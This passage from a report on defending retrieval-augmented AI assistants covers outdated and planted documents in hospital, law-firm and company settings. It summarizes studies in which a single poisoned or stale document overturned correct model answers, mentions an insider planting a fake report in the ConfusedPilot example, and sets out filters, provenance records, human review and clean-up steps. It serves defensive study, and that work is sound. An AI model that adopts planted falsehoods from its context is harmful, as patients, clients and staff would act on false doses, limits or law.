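Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested this approach with 209 questions about past or future versions of French tax law. When the corpus contained only current law, the retriever never found the right version, and 11 models averaged 2.7% correct. With dated versions and a retriever that used the dates, they averaged 98.3%. The first score was low partly because the researchers chose questions whose answers weren't in the current text. The second score is more informative,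 although most questions named the relevant article, which made it easier to find.

Someone still has to choose the right date. The law in force at the time of the events, not the lawsuit, usually governs a dispute. But a date lookup alone can't settle the exceptions noted in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), such as newer rules that better protect people's rights.

### Dates that models misread

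Letting the model choose which version of a document to use is risky. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs law. The best averaged 68.5% across all tasks, but accuracy reached only 26.7% when the models had to recognize that the version they were given didn't apply to the question.

Outdated documents can also override a model's correct answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. Adding a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without one.

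In another test, the researchers changed only the date of the question, so that the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. Once the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A label such as "replaced on June 1, 2024" therefore probably works better than "published in 2019".

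Irrelevant dates can make a model's answers less accurate. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and the date on which software had supposedly collected it. The collection date has no bearing on which version is newer, but swapping the two collection dates lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. The losses were about the same when the models were told to ignore those dates. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were far less affected, losing at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia questions. Unless a system has passed such a test, it is safer to leave collection dates out of the context.

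### When the record has gaps

A model may rely on an incomplete record over the documents in front of it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Newer standards had replaced some of those cited. With a complete record of replacements, each model caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 the models caught.

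| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | With a warning that the record was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped only a little. The warning worked much better for three of the models but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly flagged eight of 48 standards that were still in force, compared with none when it relied on the record. An organization with an incomplete record should include the warning and, where a mistake would be serious, check the original source.

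Models are also bad at recognizing retracted research when they have no record of the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models, which had no web access, wrongly classified the article as not retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound articles. A medical corpus therefore needs a regular check against a list of retractions.

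### Origin and truth

A document can have a complete record of its origin, with valid signatures, and still contain false statements. *Beyond the Document* (2026) points out that a signature authenticates a statement but not the facts behind it. In the London case, a real staff member saved the false diabetes diagnosis in a patient's record. If the practice had signed its entries, that one would have had a valid signature.

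Trust levels can also favor the wrong person. In the motorcycle crash case, the nurse was right and the doctors' notes were wrong, so a system that ranked doctors above nurses would have made the error harder to find. An anonymous warning about a faulty ventilator could also be right, but a system that deletes all unsigned text would lose it.

Provenance is still useful because it limits who can plant a falsehood. An attacker can type a health ministry's name into a forged guideline, but can't produce the ministry's signature without its key. If software takes the author's name from the verified signature rather than the text, invented endorsements become much less convincing. Signatures don't stop insiders from planting false documents. The saleswoman in the *ConfusedPilot* example could have signed her fake report with her own key, although the executive would then have seen that it came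 from her.

A record of where each document came from also helps stop copies from counting as independent support. In the earlier example of a drug withdrawal, a second report counted as evidence only if it wasn't a copy of the first. A copy and an independent report could have identical wording, so only their history would distinguish them. For the crash patient, a record of copying would have shown that the doctors' repeated notes all came from one examination, which was older than the nurse's observation. Models can use this information when it is spelled out. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing two reports of one observation with reports of two separate observations shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But the record won't identify a copy that someone retyped or paraphrased without naming the source.

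A record of sources also makes errors easier to correct. If the assistant's saved note about Harlow includes a link to the wiki page, staff who fix the page can find the note and fix it too. Without the link, they would have to search for every mention of $500,000 and work out which ones were wrong.

A system can use trust levels without using them to decide whether a document is true. For example, software could prevent the anonymous ventilator warning from changing any patient's treatment by itself but still send it to an engineer, who can inspect the machine.

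## Combining the defenses and removing a false document

Warning prompts, filters and provenance records each miss some false documents and reject some true ones. An organization can combine several of them, but together they may protect it less than their separate test results suggest.

### Choosing a method for each question

One way to combine defenses is to let software pick a different one for each question. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, built a system called Med-TrustRouter that does this for medical questions. It first collects five candidate answers:

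- Direct answer: the model uses only what it learned in training.
- Retrieval: the model answers from the supplied text.
- Reflection: the model reviews a supplied chain of reasoning and then answers.
- Verification: a second model checks the direct answer without seeing the supplied text.
- Reconciliation: the model writes down what it knows, compares this with the supplied text and discards whatever seems unreliable.

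Another model judges whether the supplied text is trustworthy. From that judgment and the agreement among the answers, Med-TrustRouter estimates how likely each method is to be right, and gives it a score:

score = (p − d) − 0.25 × u

Here p is the method's estimated chance of being right, d is the direct answer's estimated chance of being right, and u is the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the direct answer has a 60% chance of being right and reconciliation has a 70% chance, with an uncertainty of 0.08. Reconciliation scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the system switches to it if no other method scores higher. If the uncertainty were above 0.30, the system would keep the direct answer. However, when the judging model marks the text as trustworthy, the system always chooses retrieval or reflection.

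The team tested the system on seven sets of questions. Four contained planted text, either false evidence (such as an outdated guideline) or a faulty chain of reasoning. The three clean sets were MedQA and MedMCQA, which contain exam questions, and PubMedQA, which contains questions about research abstracts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main model. Med-Adv is the largest set with false evidence, and Astute RAG and InstructRAG are earlier methods.

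| Method | Average of seven sets | Worst set | PubMedQA (clean) | Med-Adv (false evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.0 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 86.4 |
| Retrieval | 56.4 | 21.7 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Reflection | 60.3 | 30.9 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Verification | 73.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 85.9 |
| Reconciliation (Astute RAG) | 76.3 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 91.1 |
| InstructRAG | 78.0 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 91.1 |
| Med-TrustRouter | 78.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 88.1 |

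No fixed method did well on every set. Retrieval helped a great deal on PubMedQA but did great damage on Med-Adv. Reconciliation ignored much of the sound evidence on PubMedQA. Med-TrustRouter's lead over InstructRAG in average accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage is on the worst set, although the two hardest sets had only 85 and 97 test questions.

About 84% of Med-TrustRouter's average improvement over direct answers came from PubMedQA. On the four poisoned sets combined, it corrected 93 wrong direct answers but made 75 right ones wrong. So it mostly learned to use good evidence without losing much accuracy to bad evidence, which is valuable but different from detecting falsehoods.

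Keeping the direct answer was safe on the poisoned sets because the model could already answer 68–89% of their questions unaided. None of the seven sets tested facts that exist only in an organization's own files, and the model would not be able to answer questions about those facts unaided.

Med-TrustRouter needs about 5.8 model calls per question and costs an estimated $6.94 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.87 for direct answers. A hospital asking 50,000 questions a year would pay about $347 instead of $43, so the delay from the extra calls would probably matter more to it than the added expense. The hospital would also need questions with known answers to train the system. A simple majority vote among the same five answers costs as much, and its worst score was only 59.8%.

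### Layers that fail together

Most organizations will instead put their defenses one after another. Suppose a hospital tests three layers separately. Its filter misses 30% of planted falsehoods, its model adopts 20%, and its reviewer misses 50%. If these failures are independent, 3% of falsehoods get through:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03

But a falsehood plausible enough to pass the filter may also get past the model and the reviewer. Suppose a fifth of the falsehoods are well written and pass each layer 90% of the time. To keep each layer's overall pass rate the same, the rest must pass the filter 15% of the time, the model 2.5% and the reviewer 40%. The table follows 1,000 falsehoods through the three layers.

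| Falsehoods remaining | If failures are independent | Well written | Others | Total with well-written falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| After the filter | 300 | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| After the model | 60 | 162 | 3 | 165 |
| After the reviewer | 30 | 146 | 1 | 147 |

About 15% now get through, five times as many as before, although each layer's separate test result is unchanged. The reviewer misses 147 of the 165 false answers that arrive, or 89%, because the earlier layers have already caught the easy ones. The hospital would discover this only by sending the same falsehoods through all three layers and counting how many get through.

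These figures are invented, but the orthodontic audit described earlier gives some reason to expect such overlap, because different models tended to make serious errors on the same questions.

A fourth layer helps most if it doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. A second filter with the same weaknesses as the first would stop only 16 of the remaining 147 falsehoods. Comparing the text with the prescription record would stop 103 if it caught 70% of both kinds.

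### How often people follow wrong AI advice

Many real reviewers may do worse than the one in that example. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Asking staff whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to check it.

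Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

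Physicians who received sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. If the harm was confined to the three cases with flawed recommendations, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial's scores measure how much worse the diagnoses became, which isn't quite the same as how often physicians followed wrong advice.

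In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

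Nearly all of those changes occurred when the physician thought that a cited passage supported the system's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Decisions | Gave up the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the wrong answer | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may also have read the citations more generously. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on citations to expose false documents. The sources in this study were genuine guidelines and textbooks, so they could only seem to support a wrong answer. A poisoned document actually supports it, so a reviewer who checks only whether the answer matches the document will approve it.

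Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms. The review reports that correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can probably often check such notes against a recording or their own memory of the visit. Another literature review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

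Simulations may also exaggerate how readily doctors in real clinics copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who hadn't. Software could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the assessments wholesale. But the comparison didn't involve planted errors, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught any.

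Evidence on lawyers is much thinner. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures. In the closest trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had law students complete realistic assignments with and without AI. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025), the finished work contained three hallucinations when the 127 students used a retrieval tool and 11 when they used OpenAI's o1-preview. Nobody planted wrong advice, so these counts don't show what share of errors the students caught.

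A rule requiring review doesn't ensure that the review happens or works. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams notes that the policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required.

### What a reviewer needs to see

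To catch a false source, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. For each claim that matters, the screen should show:

- the exact sentence in the source that supports the claim
- the source's author and date, and whether someone copied the statement from elsewhere
- any other document in the files that gives a different answer
- the original record that can settle the question, such as a prescription or a signed contract

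In the earlier apixaban example, showing the reviewer only the sentence would make matters worse, because the clinic note does contain the wrong dose. The note's history would make the reviewer suspicious, and the current prescription would settle which dose is correct. Chanda and colleagues withheld the names of the guidelines and textbooks from their physicians, so their experiment doesn't show how much such details would have helped. They suggest testing displays that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same topic.

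A reviewer also has to look for what the draft leaves out. Williams points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the draft reveals a missing authority, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it. The same problem arises if a false "nil known" leads an assistant to omit an allergy warning. A fixed checklist helps, because an allergy field in every discharge letter prompts the reviewer to check for allergies even when the draft has no warning.

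*For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a hospital would need 75 hours of staff time each day to edit 1,000 drafts, so it makes sense to reserve the closest checks for doses, allergies and other facts that could quickly cause harm if wrong.

### Removing a false document

Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example discovers in September that its sales wiki still gives Harlow's old credit limit of $500,000. Correcting the page won't correct the assistant's saved note, the August proposal or anything else that drew on the page. The wholesaler should take these steps:

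1. Isolate the page. Staff remove it from the assistant's search index, including every passage and embedding made from it, but keep a locked copy with its edit history. They will need the original wording to look for copies.
2. Find what came from it. They start a list with the wiki page and add every document, summary and memory whose record names the page as a source. They then look for anything made from those items, and continue until nothing new turns up. Searches for "$500,000" and for similar passages can find copies without a record, but someone has to check each result.
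3. List the affected answers. The answer log shows each time the page or one of its descendants was in the context. Some of those answers may have concerned Harlow's delivery address and never used the limit. Rerunning the questions several times with and without the false text helps to separate them.
4. Notify the people who acted. The account manager and anyone who approved an order need to know the false figure, the correct one and which decisions to reconsider.
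5. Correct the source. The page should show the new limit and state that it replaced the old one in March. Staff should also repair whatever let the old figure survive. If someone planted it, they should check that person's other documents.
6. Retest. In a copy of the system, testers ask the original questions again in several wordings, and check that the assistant still answers other questions about Harlow. The case then joins the regular tests.

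The order can change when the danger is urgent. If a false dose has reached discharge letters, the hospital should call the patients it already knows are affected before it finishes searching for copies of the false document. A law firm may need to correct a filing with the court just as quickly.

A document can also be false because its source is false, as with the journal article that cited the bixonimania preprints. The organization can't correct someone else's paper, but it can block the paper from its own corpus and record why, so that the next automatic import doesn't bring it back.

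### The logs this needs

| Log | What it records | Steps that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Every version, with its author, source and date | Isolate, correct |
| Derived text | The passages behind each summary, letter and memory | Find copies |
| Answers | The question, full context, model version, instructions, answer, user and time | List answers, retest |
| Actions | Orders placed, letters sent and drafts signed after an answer | Notify |

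The answer log has to store the context as it was when the assistant answered, because the wiki page may have changed since. The log also has to stay outside the corpus, or the assistant can retrieve its own old answers, including the false ones.

There is little evidence on how long to keep these logs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hospitals commonly take six to 12 months to detect poisoned training data, and sometimes years. The estimate comes from hypothetical scenarios about a different kind of poisoning, but it suggests that logs deleted after 30 days would often be gone before anyone needed them. A year therefore seems a reasonable minimum where the law allows it.

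The logs contain sensitive information. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy laws in the United States and Europe can make it harder to search for patterns across patients. A hospital should therefore decide in advance who may search the logs after an incident. Lawyers face a similar question about who may see prompts. According to Williams, New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and court staff as records open to audit and disclosure, and one New York court has held that a litigant's prompts have conditional protection as trial preparation material.

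### Minimum defenses for three organizations

The recommendations below are a judgment from the evidence. None of the studies above tested these combinations.

All three organizations need a source record for every passage, an answer log and regular tests with planted falsehoods. They should also tell the model what to do with a doubtful fact, such as leaving it out of the draft and asking a named person to confirm it. The remaining defenses differ:

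| | Hospital | Law firm | Company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Copied or outdated chart entries | Opponents' documents and misdescribed decisions | Old versions and saved memories |
| Job for ordinary software | Copy doses and test results from the original records | Look up every citation | Block payments and orders that break limits in the accounting records |
| Check on incoming text | Flag copied notes, replaced guidelines and retracted papers | Compare extracted text with the visible page, and label each claim with the party that made it | Mark old versions as replaced, and save no memory from outside text without its source and a user's approval |
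| Job for a person | A pharmacist or doctor checks drug changes, and the patient confirms allergies | A lawyer reads each cited passage and checks that the decision is still in force | An authorized employee checks the original record before a large commitment |

The hospital depends most on original records because medical knowledge can't reveal a plausible error about one patient. It also has the least time to discover a mistake, since a patient may take the wrong dose that evening. Asking the patient takes little effort and can expose an error that appears in every document.

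Citation checks help a law firm more than a hospital because the firm can compare a claim with a published decision, and it usually has time to do so before a filing deadline. It needs a full legal database, since the free ones have gaps. Newer models still need these checks. When Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models, the newer ones often hallucinated more. A law firm also has the most reason to look for hidden text, since its opponents write many of the documents it handles.

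The company has too much unreviewed text for a person to check every document. Software limits on payments and orders still work when the assistant is wrong, as long as the accounting records are right. Memory controls matter more here than in the other two settings because a saved credit limit or preference can reappear in later work. A hospital or law firm whose assistant saves memories needs the same controls.

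Filters that follow the majority of documents aren't in the minimum set, because charts and company files contain so many copies of old errors. These filters make more sense for an assistant that searches the open web, where an attacker can plant a page but has more trouble outnumbering the genuine ones. Med-TrustRouter would also suit general medical questions better than questions about a particular patient.
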